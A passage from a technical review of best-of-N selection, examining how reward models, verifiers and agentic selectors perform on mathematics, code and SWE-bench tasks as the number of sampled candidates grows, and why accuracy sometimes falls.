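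The published statistics do not state whether the scores were pooled, but it is possible to check this for one source, the MATH responses from Pythia-12B. For these, Yano and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to the scores on each problem separately and reported the average log-likelihood per response. For a normal distribution with variance σ², this is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right)$$

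so one can work backwards to a typical variance within a problem. The results for wrong answers are close to the published variances:

| Reward model | Typical variance within a problem | Published variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 48 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 11 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-4B | 13 | 15 |
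| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 19 | 20 |

Pooling the problems would have added the differences between them, which are usually considerable, and made the published variances clearly larger. They are less than a fifth larger, which rounding and the method of averaging could explain, so they are probably averages of the variances for individual problems. Yano and colleagues' problem-by-problem counts are consistent with this. Wrong answers had the larger variance on about 80% of instances, so the pattern is not an artefact of pooling.

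Since a large variance can come from either tail, Yano and colleagues also reported a tail ratio, which is below 1 when the lower tail is longer. The table gives their figures for Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B:

| Source of the responses | Mean, correct / wrong | Variance, correct / wrong | Tail ratio, correct / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
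| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 | 0.88 / 1.3 |

On GSM8K, the reward scores of wrong answers have more than three times the variance of those of correct answers, but much of that variance is in the lower tail, where it is harmless. With Pythia-12B, the two variances are almost equal, but the wrong answers have a longer upper tail and a shorter lower tail than the correct ones. Pythia-12B's wrong answers had a higher tail ratio than its correct ones under five of the six reward models.

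The normal-score formula for the turnover point uses only means and spreads. With these averages, it predicts that wrong answers catch up at about 125 responses on GSM8K and practically never with Pythia-12B, but the tail ratios suggest that the danger may be greater with Pythia-12B. The finding that wrong answers often vary more is sound, but it is weak evidence that accuracy will fall.

### Seventeen scorers on the same pool

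To compare scorers fairly, one can give them all the same responses. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks and selected from them with 17 different scorers. These included language models acting as judges, process reward models, and *outcome reward models*, which score a whole solution instead of each step. The table shows some of their results for pools of 32, 64 and 128:

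| Scorer | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (a single solution) | 47.0% | 80.6% |
| Agentic Verifier, Qwen3-4B (their own) | 73.8 → 76.2 → 79.0% | 93.0 → 92.6 → 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process) | 65.2 → 69.4 → 70.2% | 94.5 → 94.7 → 95.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (outcome) | 54.6 → 56.4 → 55.4% | 91.2 → 90.8 → 91.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B (outcome) | 54.4 → 55.2 → 53.8% | 87.5 → 87.3 → 87.6% |
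| GRM-Gemma-2B (outcome) | 45.6 → 48.8 → 46.6% | 77.9 → 75.5 → 73.4% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 (process) | 36.0 → 31.8 → 31.0% | 66.0 → 62.1 → 57.5% |

The single-solution figures come from a separate experiment in which Zhang and colleagues revised one solution per problem and reported how many answers each revision corrected or made incorrect.

On GSM8K, five of the 17 scorers lost more than a point of accuracy when the number of sampled solutions rose from 32 to 128, and none gained more than a point. Two versions of EurusPRM lost the most, 7.5 and 8.5 points, which is too much to be noise on a benchmark with over a thousand problems. Both versions also lost 5 points on MATH-500. Even at N = 32, selecting with either version was less accurate than taking a single solution on both benchmarks. Their accuracy may have fallen from the start, or it may have risen briefly before N = 32.

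Scorers that did well with small pools also tended to gain more from large ones. On MATH-500, the six scorers with at least 60% accuracy at N = 32 gained between 0 and 5.2 points by N = 128. The seven between 50% and 60% changed by −2.0 to +1.0 points, and the four below 50% changed by −5.0 to +1.0 points.

The results on AIME 2024 are much less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues cite their verifier's rise from 46.7% to 53.3% as evidence that it keeps improving on hard problems, but this is a difference of two problems. Both versions of EurusPRM also gained two problems on AIME but lost accuracy on the three larger benchmarks.

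The scorers judged the same solutions, so differences in the generator cannot be why some curves rose and others fell. But the scorers differ in many ways, including size, training data and form of output. Process reward models also need a rule for combining step scores, and an unsuitable rule could make a good model select poorly.

### Scorers whose accuracy keeps rising

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) published the best-known rising curve in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to write solutions to MATH problems, generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and compared selection by an outcome reward model, a process reward model and majority voting. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. This method was the most accurate at every pool size,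 reached 78.2%, and extended its lead as the pool grew. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than voting.

People had labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train the process reward model. For most of this work, Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current best process reward model, and gave labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. They retrained the model after each round. Most of the labelled solutions were therefore the kind of response that becomes a distractor in a large pool.

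Two reasons for the model's success are therefore possible: the step-by-step labels and the choice of solutions. Lightman and colleagues examined them separately with much smaller models, using the large process reward model to supply the labels instead of people. In one experiment, three kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions with different labels:

- The first learned from a label for each step.
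- The second learned from a single label for the whole solution, based on the large model's judgement of its reasoning.
- The third also learned from a single label, based only on whether the final answer was correct.

Training on step labels gave the best selections from 500 responses at every training-set size. Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better when they came from the large model than when they were based on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the second difference to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which final-answer labels mark as correct. The training labels of Cobbe and colleagues have the same flaw. Better labels improved selection in this experiment, but that does not establish that bad labels cause accuracy to fall at large N.

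In another experiment, a small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers filled 80% of the new training set with the highest-scoring wrong ones. They estimated that labelling this set was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random solutions. Retraining the small model during the process brought no further benefit, and they could not explain why the retraining was unstable.

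The large process reward model also did well on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams published after the base model's training data. With 100 responses per question, the response it selected was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for voting. The model therefore worked on some new questions, though the solutions came from the same generator.

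Zhang and colleagues' Agentic Verifier writes out an examination of each solution before scoring it. One pass checks that each step follows from the last, and another works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions of the problem. Both can run short Python programs. The score is the average of the two passes' probabilities that the solution is correct.

The same base model, Qwen3-4B, served as an ordinary judge in the comparison, so the effect of the changes is visible on identical solutions:

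| Verifier | MATH-500, N = 32 → 128 | Gaokao 2023, N = 32 → 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B as an ordinary judge | 70.0 → 72.4% | 52.2 → 51.9% |
| Agentic Verifier without Python | 73.2 → 77.4% | 52.0 → 55.1% |
| Agentic Verifier with Python | 73.8 → 79.0% | 54.5 → 57.4% |

On Gaokao 2023, a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions, the curve changed from flat to rising even without Python. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is much larger than the verifier's 6.6-point gain over the ordinary Qwen3-4B judge because it is measured against Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. The verifier also used more tokens, averaging 8,349 per solution, or over a million for a pool of 128, compared with 2,560 per solution for the ordinary judge.

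In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write the responses and to check them repeatedly. They reported that verification became more accurate as the pool of responses grew, which they called implicit scaling. They attributed this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to verify with confidence. The very highest scores then go increasingly to correct answers, which is the condition under which large pools help, even if the verifier gets no better at judging any particular response.

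Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) improved selection by combining many imperfect scorers. Their method, Weaver, uses very few correctness labels to estimate how reliable each reward model and judge is, then weights their scores accordingly. With Llama 3.3 70B generating the responses, Weaver chose correct answers much more often than majority voting or taking a single response did. A wrong answer that gets an extreme score from one scorer is less likely to be selected when others disagree, but errors the scorers share remain, as they do with panels of judges.

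### Document search

Search engines often work in two stages. A fast retriever finds a list of possibly relevant documents, and a slower *reranker* scores each one against the query and reorders the list. Like best-of-N selection, reranking relies on the highest scores in a pool. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob et al., 2024) found that as rerankers scored more documents, the quality of the results improved at first and then declined, sometimes to below that of the retriever alone. The rerankers also sometimes gave high scores to documents with no apparent connection to the query.

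Document search is only partly like best-of-N, because the retriever puts the most promising documents first instead of drawing each one from the same distribution. Each additional batch therefore contains fewer relevant documents. Once the list contains all the relevant ones, extending it can only add wrong candidates, as in the fixed pool discussed earlier.

Suppose that each query has one relevant document, which is among the retriever's first 10 results for 60% of queries, the first 100 for 85% and the first 1,000 for 95%. The reranker is very good, and scores the relevant document three standard deviations higher on average than irrelevant ones. Scores for both kinds of document are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

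| Documents scored | Relevant document included | Ranked first if included | Ranked first overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 100 | 85% | 68% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 41% | 39% |

The overall success rate rises and then falls, even though a higher score always means a higher chance of relevance within each list. If a language model were sampling the candidates independently, accuracy with this scorer would never fall. A decline in reranking is therefore much weaker evidence of misleading top scores than a decline in best-of-N. The irrelevant documents with high scores are better evidence, because they show that at least some of the rerankers' errors were the kind the distractor account describes.

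### What a falling curve leaves open

A real fall in best-of-N accuracy means that some high scores are misleading, but several causes could produce the same curve. The wrong solutions that EurusPRM selected on GSM8K may have been unlike anything in its training data, or they may have been ordinary mistakes that it had learned to score highly. The rule for combining step scores may also have favoured an irrelevant feature. For example, multiplying step probabilities tends to penalise long solutions whether or not they are correct.

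Rising curves do not show why accuracy improves, either. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the test solutions. The verifier's advantage over other scorers could come partly from this overlap, and removing Python does not test whether it does. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model on mistakes it had scored highly, which exposed it to more such mistakes and also corrected the scores it gave them.

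The same ambiguity affects an experiment discussed later, in which accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls under a standard reward model.

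## Measured accuracy curves in programming and software agents

In mathematics, a candidate is a written solution. In programming, it may be a short function, as on HumanEval, or a *patch*, a set of edits to the files of an existing project. Software agents write patches over dozens of steps, in which they search the code, edit files, run commands and read the output. The complete log of these steps is the agent's *trajectory*. A selector may use the trajectory, the patch alone, or the results of running the patched code. It may also evaluate each candidate separately or several together, and this choice affects how well its accuracy holds up as the pool of candidates grows.

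Most of the published curves come from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from Python projects. The agent receives an issue's description and the project's code, then writes a patch, which the benchmark grades with tests the agent has not seen. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch, while others already pass and must keep passing. End-to-end accuracy is the share of issues on which the selected patch passes every test, so one issue changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

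### Selectors that got worse with more patches

Gao and Tian (2025), in *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified*, report results from Trae, a software agent built by a ByteDance team. The team removed patches that broke the project's existing tests, then had OpenAI's o1 model choose among the rest. The success rate peaked with five or six candidate patches. With eight or nine, it was lower than with three or four, although coverage was still rising.

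In their post, the team does not say which model wrote the patches at each pool size. They used three models, whose single attempts succeeded between 52% and 63% of the time. If the weaker models supplied the later patches, the average patch became worse as the pool grew, and even choosing at random would have become less accurate.

This objection does not apply to the curves in a longer report on the system, *Trae Agent* (2025). The report used pools of one to ten patches, drawn from each of three models separately and from all three in rotation, and average patch quality stayed about the same as the pools grew. It compared Trae's selector with two existing methods. Augment shows a language model the issue and the candidate patches and has it pick the best match. DeiBase has the model write a justification and a confidence score for each patch, then takes the patch with the highest score.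 Each method also ran on pools pruned of duplicates and patches that failed the project's existing tests. With or without pruning, the accuracy of both existing methods generally rose and then fell as the pool grew, while Trae's selector was still improving at ten patches.

The report gives exact figures for pools of three:

| Selector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | All three models |
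| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 53.4% | 61.3% | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| DeiBase | 53.5% | 62.3% | 53.1% | 55.9% |
| Augment | 55.4% | 63.1% | 54.9% | 58.9% |
| Augment with pruning | 59.3% | 64.3% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| Trae's selector | 62.3% | 66.4% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| Coverage | 66.2% | 70.0% | 63.0% | 73.4% |

The methods that later declined were weak to begin with. DeiBase was barely better than random choice with single-model pools and slightly worse than random with the mixed pool. When a selector's advantage is this small, a larger pool can erase it even if accuracy drops by no more than a few points.

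Trae's selector is an agent that can open the project's files and write and run its own tests, for up to 30 rounds, before it chooses a patch. With N candidates, the system runs this agent up to N times and submits the patch with the most votes, stopping early if the first half of the votes agree. Larger pools therefore usually get more votes as well as more patches. Part of the rise in accuracy may come from the extra votes, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of adding patches. The report also tests the system with parts removed one at a time, mostly with pools of three. With pools of ten, it tests only the removal of the pruning steps, and reports that accuracy correlated strongly with the number of patches left to choose from. That comparison covers four versions of the system at a single pool size, so it doesn't show which part keeps accuracy rising as the pool grows.

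### A reward model that declined on a planning task

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, found a decline with a trained reward model. The task was planning, not programming: in PDDL, which shares its name with a standard language for planning problems, an agent tries to reach a goal by giving text commands. The measure was the average share of the task completed, not the share of tasks solved. They compared three selectors, all built on Llama-3-8B:

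- The *explicit* reward model learned to predict the eventual reward from each intermediate step. To obtain the labels, the researchers let an agent continue from the same step several times and averaged the results.
- The *implicit* reward model learned only from the final rewards of complete trajectories. Its score depends on how much more probable an agent's actions are under the trained model than under the original one.
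- A language-model judge, with no extra training, read the candidates and picked one.

The explicit model kept improving as the number of candidates grew. The implicit model got worse beyond a certain number, and the judge gained little. The implicit model's score for a trajectory depends only on that trajectory, which rules out Xia and colleagues' suggestion that too many candidates confuse it. If the decline is real, some poor trajectories must have had very high scores, as in the distractor account.

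Both reward models were trained on three other tasks but not on PDDL, yet selection accuracy declined with only one of them. Unfamiliarity with the task is therefore not enough to cause a decline. How a reward model is trained to score must also matter, but the two models differed in both their labels and their training examples, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

With five candidates, the explicit model's score rose to 33.3%, compared with 26.0% for the implicit model and 22.9% for the judge. All three were below the 37.7% scored by a single trajectory in which the agent always took its most probable action. The sampled trajectories were probably worse on average than that one, so selection first had to make up for the difference.

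The explicit model did much better across nine tasks, raising the average score from 52.7% to 61.5% with five candidates. It also raised the average for agents that had not supplied its training data, by 12.6 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent and 7.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B. However, Qwen2.5-14B's score on one set of tool-use tasks dropped from 80.0% to 48.3%.

### Rising curves from trained verifiers

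The best-known rising curve for software agents is in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025). They built 2,438 training tasks from real projects and used them to train an agent and a verifier, each with 32 billion parameters. The verifier's input is a whole trajectory, including the issue, the commands and their output. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", as opposed to "no", when asked whether the agent succeeded. They trained it on 1,318 successful and 1,318 unsuccessful trajectories.

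On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt solved 20.6% of issues. Selection by the verifier raised this to 29.8% with 8 attempts and 32.0% with 16, while coverage rose to 37.8% and 42.8%. Pan and colleagues describe the gains as roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The last doubling added 2.2 percentage points, or 11 issues. The 16-attempt result comes from a single pool of 16 attempts per issue, whereas the results for fewer attempts are averages over 100 random subsets of that pool.

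The benefit of more attempts also depended on the verifier. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Lite (300 issues), success rates with a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four attempts, for both a small and a large agent. With a 32-billion-parameter verifier, they were still improving at eight attempts, by which point the large agent's success rate had risen from 19.7% to 26.3%.

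Pan and colleagues also varied the verifier's training data. With a verifier trained only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, accuracy levelled off at about 22%, barely above that of a single attempt, but did not fall. When the agent's own trajectories were added to the training data, accuracy reached 27% with eight attempts. This fits the idea that verifiers score unfamiliar candidates badly. However, the mixed set was also about three times as large, with 875 successful trajectories from the agent added to 443 from GPT-4o and Claude. Training on the agent's own trajectories alone helped less than training on the mixture, which suggests that variety or quantity matters too.

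Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, report a steeper rise with a stronger agent. A single attempt solved 61.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and selecting one of eight attempts solved 70.8%, with coverage at 76.2%. Their scorer, SWE-World, is a language model that predicts the outcome of running the tests. Given the modified files, the test cases and the patch, it generates a simulated test report and a predicted result. The system scores each patch three times and submits the patch with the highest average, breaking ties at random.

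The test cases may give this scorer an advantage. It was trained on reports from the tests that determine whether a patch is correct, and it seems to receive the same kind of tests as input when it selects. If these are the benchmark's hidden tests, the input would specify exactly what a patch has to satisfy. Someone with a new bug would not have that information, so the curve would overstate how well selection works in ordinary use.

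Song and colleagues describe selection as closely tracking coverage. At eight attempts, selection accuracy was 93% of coverage, but random choice would have reached 81% because the agent solved many issues on nearly every attempt. The scorer gained 9.4 of the 14.8 percentage points between random choice and coverage.

### Comparing two trajectories at a time

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training, to score two trajectories at a time on a scale from 1 to 20. Each trajectory's score is the average of all the marks on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, whereas an ordinary judge would give a single mark. If the model puts 60% on a mark of 15 and 40% on 16, the score is 15.4. Kwok and colleagues repeat this eight times for each of three criteria and average the results.

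Averaging over the possible marks avoids most ties. On pairs of trajectories for the same task, an ordinary judge gave both the same mark 27% of the time. In one pair, the task was to make a database query faster. The better agent had checked on the real database that the new query gave the same results as the old one, while the other agent had tested on a database it made itself. In 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge that marked from 1 to 5 preferred the correct trajectory 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking its ties at random would have given 56 correct choices. Averaging over the same five marks gave 69, and averaging over 20 marks gave 77.

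The number of distinct scores matters more in large pools, where many candidates can tie for the top score and the choice among them is random. A finer scale can raise the accuracy limit if the small differences in score are related to correctness, or lower it if they are misleading.

To choose among many candidates, the system compares each one with its neighbours in a random ring, takes the best few as reference points, and compares all the others with those. With 20 candidates and 3 reference points, this takes at most 74 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 190. The prompt length doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

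The measured gains are modest. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, selecting from five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, selecting from one attempt by each of three models solved 78.2% of issues, compared with 76.1% for the average attempt. Always using the best of the three models would have solved 76.8%, only seven fewer issues than selection. Each result covers a single pool size, so neither shows the shape of the curve.

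### Choosing patches by running tests

A selector can run the patches instead of reading them. In *TestGRAD*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write new tests for each issue and run them on every candidate patch. A test helps in choosing only if some patches pass it and others fail, so the system looks for one that does this. If it finds none, a language model revises the tests using a record of what has already failed, and the system tries again. Once a test separates the patches, the system calls a language model again to choose one based on the results.

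This method solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues with patches from four different agents, compared with 79.2% for a single agent and 80.6% for the Trae selector. The agents differ in quality, so adding one differs from drawing another sample from the same model.

Poor tests can make selection harmful. When He and colleagues removed the repeated rounds of revision, the success rate dropped by 9.2%, to below the single agent's. A test with an outdated expectation rejects correct patches, so a wrong patch that meets the expectation looks better than all of them. The verifier's mistake makes this patch a distractor, even though nothing about the patch is unusual. Choosing the patch that passes the most tests, instead of looking for a test that separates the patches, lowered the success rate by 3.4%.

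### Failures that selection cannot fix

The published figures are enough to separate failures of coverage from failures of selection. In the table, "possible gain" is coverage minus single-attempt accuracy.

| Selector and pool | Single attempt | Selected | Coverage | Share of possible gain | Failures with no correct candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues, 8 attempts | 20.6% | 29.8% | 37.8% | 53% | 89% |
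| Pan and colleagues, 16 attempts | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% | 84% |
| Song and colleagues, 8 attempts | 61.4% | 70.8% | 76.2% | 64% | 82% |
| Trae's selector, 3 models | 56.3% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 55% | 77% |
| Augment, same patches | 56.3% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 15% | 65% |
| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% | 72% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% | 58% |

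In every row, most of the remaining failures had no correct candidate, so a perfect selector would not have solved them either. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the same result for pools of eight patches. In the mathematics experiments with thousands of responses, by contrast, coverage was close to 100% and nearly every failure was due to selection.

Adding samples never removes a correct patch from the pool, so a shortage of correct patches can limit accuracy but can't make it fall as the pool grows. The declines in the ByteDance experiments therefore came from poor selection, even if most of the unsolved issues had no correct patch to select.

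### Accuracy across issues and within one issue

Papers often support a scorer by reporting its accuracy over candidates pooled from all issues. Iyengar's figures for SWE-bench Verified showed that this overstates how well the scorer selects, because a selector only compares patches for the same issue. The pooled AUC was 0.79, while the AUC within an issue was 0.75. If the AUC were the same on every issue, using the pooled figure would overstate the gain from a second attempt by 16%.

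The difference can be far larger. Consider an invented scorer for the agent of Song and colleagues that approves every patch on the issues the agent solved at least once in eight attempts, and rejects every patch on the others. It knows which issues are within the agent's reach but nothing about individual patches:

| Measure | SWE-World | Invented scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy over all patches | 71.6% | 85.2% |
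| Share of approved patches that are correct | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Share of correct patches approved | 71.4% | 100% |
| Success rate when choosing from eight | 70.8% | 61.4% |

The invented scorer is better on all three pooled measures, and its pooled AUC would be about 0.81. But all the patches for an issue get the same score, so it chooses at random and gains nothing from a larger pool. (The text of the *SWE-Master* paper swaps the first two figures for SWE-World. The order in its results table, used here, is the one that fits: it implies that about 58% of the patches were correct, which matches the success rate of an earlier version of the agent.)

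Kwok and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing correct and failed trajectories for the same task. Their scorer ranked about 78% of these pairs correctly. Even from this figure, we cannot predict how well the scorer will do with 20 candidates.

### Possible reasons for the declines

*Trae Agent* offers two explanations for its rivals' declines. One is that larger pools are harder because the worst possible choices get worse faster than the best possible choices improve. With ten patches, the best possible choices would have scored about 21 points above the average patch, and the worst about 27 points below it. This gap measures how much the choice matters, but it doesn't by itself explain a decline, because the accuracy of random choice stays level however wide the gap grows. Trae's selector faced the same gap, and its accuracy rose.

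The other explanation is the length of the prompt. A judge that reads all the patches together has more to read as the pool grows, and can more easily miss relevant details. In the planning experiment, the input eventually exceeded the judge's limit and the software cut off the rest, so the judge never saw some candidates in full. This kind of decline isn't caused by misleading scores at the top of a distribution. The same judge might keep improving if it scored each patch separately.

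Pruning gives only a rough test of this idea. Removing duplicates cut the number of patches by about 29% on average, and both rival methods still declined. But after pruning, a pool of ten still contains about seven patches, more than the five or six at which the o1 selector had peaked. Adding irrelevant text to a small pool would be a better test, because it would lengthen the prompt without adding wrong patches.

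The hidden tests may also mislabel patches. He and colleagues cite evidence that patches can pass a benchmark's tests and still behave differently from the developers' own fix, much as wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests. Tests can also reject good patches, for instance by requiring an exact error message that the issue never mentions. A judge that scores clearer messages higher would then choose a failing patch more often as more patches were sampled, even if the patch were good. Random labelling errors, by contrast, lower the curve without bending it downwards. Because all the selectors in the Trae comparison were evaluated against the same labels, mislabelling could explain the declines only if the rival judges favoured mislabelled patches and Trae's selector did not.

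Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline. Suppose that going from six patches to ten changes the outcome on 50 of the 500 issues. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the net result would typically vary by about seven issues, or 1.4 points, so a drop of two points would be weak evidence of a real decline. For pools of three, the Trae researchers repeated each selection three times and found standard deviations of at most about one point. But every method chose from the same stored patches, so this doesn't include the variation from generating new ones. The researchers also tested whether Trae's selector differed significantly from its rivals, but not whether each rival's result at ten patches differed from its peak. Still, the decline is probably real, because a similar one appeared with o1 as the judge and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for two different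 selection methods. Its size is uncertain, and all of this evidence comes from one company working on a competing selector.

The implicit reward model scored each trajectory in the planning task separately, so prompt length could not have caused its decline. Of these declines, this one most closely matches the distractor account, but it is one curve on one task.

The rising curves may stop too early to show a decline. In an earlier example with normal scores, accuracy rose until about 19 responses before it fell, so an experiment that stopped at 16 would have recorded only the rise. Pan and colleagues stopped at 16 attempts, and Song and colleagues stopped at 8. Growing coverage can also hide a decline in selection. Between 8 and 16 attempts in the SWE-Gym experiment, selection accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but coverage grew by 13%, so the success rate still rose. Once coverage stops growing,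 the same loss of selection accuracy would lower the success rate.

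## Experiments that change the candidate pool or the selection rule

Sampling more responses produces a pool with more correct answers, more wrong answers and more extreme scores. Experiments that change only one of these can better show why accuracy falls. If distractors are the cause, adding wrong answers to a pool should lower accuracy, and removing the wrong answers that act as distractors should raise it. A selection rule that depends less on the single highest score should also lose less accuracy as the pool grows.

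### Adding wrong solutions to one correct one

In *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025) varied the number of wrong solutions in a model's prompt. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each of the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 780 times, then picked two questions that it usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Each new prompt contained one correct solution and between 0 and 12 wrong ones, in random order, and the model wrote a fresh answer. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong solutions grew.

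A random pick from the solutions in the prompt is right half the time with one wrong solution and 7.7% of the time with 12 wrong ones. As with any fixed pool, the fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence. A second experiment by Bateni and colleagues used five solutions per prompt, with varying proportions of correct and wrong ones. If the five are ordinary samples, a random pick is right as often as a single attempt. Gemini's new answers beat its single attempts by about 40% on these two questions, so it did much better than a random pick. With 30 calls per setting, the standard error can reach nine points, and two questions are too few to generalise from.

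The larger problem is that Gemini read all the solutions together. As with the judges that read every patch at once, a long prompt may have lowered its accuracy, which would not affect a reward model that scores each solution separately. Gemini may also have copied a mistake that several solutions shared. In one version of their theory, Bateni and colleagues blame the number of solutions alone. The new answer is correct with probability q<sup>k−1</sup> if at least one of the k solutions in the prompt is correct, and never otherwise. If each solution is correct with probability x, independently of the others, accuracy is

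$$q^{k-1}\left(1-(1-x)^k\right)$$

With x = 20% and q = 0.9, accuracy rises from 20% with one solution to 44% with five, then falls to 29% with 12 and 13% with 20. Misleading scores can't cause this fall, because solutions in this model have no scores. The theory probably exaggerates the fall, because it assumes that a second correct solution in the prompt doesn't help. But it shows that a system can produce the familiar rise and fall simply by reading too many solutions at once.

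### Removing wrong programs before ranking

Orlanski and colleagues worked in the other direction and removed programs before their reward models ranked the rest. The main experiment used 128 programs per CodeContests problem from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. The filters were a syntax check, a *linter* (a tool that looks for likely errors without running the code), and the first one or ten of a problem's tests. The reward models had 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy, along with a vote for the most common program text:

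| Filter | Vote | 500M reward model | 1.5B reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.55% | 5.33% | 6.34% |
| Syntax check | 2.55% | 5.79% | 6.58% |
| Linter | 2.67% | 5.34% | 6.60% |
| First test | 15.72% | 15.75% | 16.86% |
| First ten tests | 17.12% | 17.54% | 18.06% |

Running every test gives 20.69%, which is also the coverage of a pool of 64, because a program counts as correct if it passes every test. Ten tests therefore raise the larger reward model's selection accuracy from 31% to 87%.

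This is weaker support for the distractor account than it appears, because removing wrong candidates can never lower selection accuracy when each has its own score, and removing every distractor would raise it to 100% by definition. An experiment can show whether a group of programs, identified without looking at their scores, contains most of the distractors. But the groups here differ greatly in size. The syntax check and the linter removed 1.3% and 2.6% of programs on average, while ten tests removed 90% to 97% of those for CodeContests. Ten tests would have raised accuracy a great deal regardless of where the reward model had ranked the programs that failed.

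Orlanski and colleagues also found that programs that failed tests had a mean rank of 65 out of 128, compared with the 97 already mentioned for syntax errors. They conclude that the reward model placed the test failures about 31 positions too high. The comparison is misleading, at least for CodeContests, because the mean rank of a group that includes nearly the whole pool is always close to the middle. If failures made up 95% of the pool, their mean rank would be about 68 even if a perfect reward model put them all at the bottom.

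### The small bugs

The top of the ranking is more informative. Orlanski and colleagues searched the programs that the reward model ranked in its top 16, but that failed the first test, for code patterns that are rare in correct programs. Three patterns were 22 to 46 times as common in these failures as in correct programs: loops that run while a list has a certain length, arithmetic on very large integers, and removing items from a list while looping over it.

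The last of these is easy to miss when reading. A loop that removes even numbers from the list 2, 4, 5 deletes the 2, which moves the 4 into first place. The loop then advances to second place, so it skips the 4 and leaves it in the list. Another common mistake is leaving out a single character. In Python, `7//2` gives 3 but `7/2` gives 3.5, and even `int(x/2)` differs from `x//2` when x is a negative odd number.

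If the reward model recognised these bugs, they would be rarer among its favourites than in the whole pool. Mostly they were not:

| Pattern in CodeContests programs | All programs | Top 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/` instead of `//` | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| `.remove()` inside a loop | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| `while len()` loop | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| `sorted()` without a key | 4.8% | 2.5% |

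Orlanski and colleagues suggest that such programs score well because their text looks almost the same as a correct program's. This fits the examples but explains only part of the problem. All five patterns together would cover less than 10% of the top 16 even if no program contained more than one. Since most of the programs for these problems were wrong, many highly ranked failures must have had other faults.

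### How much of the gain comes from running the code

After ten tests, a simple vote reaches 17.12% without using the reward model. Filtering raises the reward model's result by 11.7 points, and the vote alone accounts for 10.8 of them. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the information in the tests rather than from giving the reward model a cleaner pool.

The reward model's contribution after filtering also varied with the model that wrote the programs:

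| Generator | Reward model, no filter | Vote after ten tests | Reward model after ten tests | All tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500M | 0.61% | 1.65% | 2.15% | 2.16% |
| 1.5B | 2.62% | 5.73% | 5.75% | 7.83% |
| 3B | 5.76% | 12.16% | 13.04% | 14.92% |
| 7B | 6.34% | 17.12% | 18.06% | 20.69% |
| 14B | 12.86% | 25.83% | 28.10% | 31.98% |

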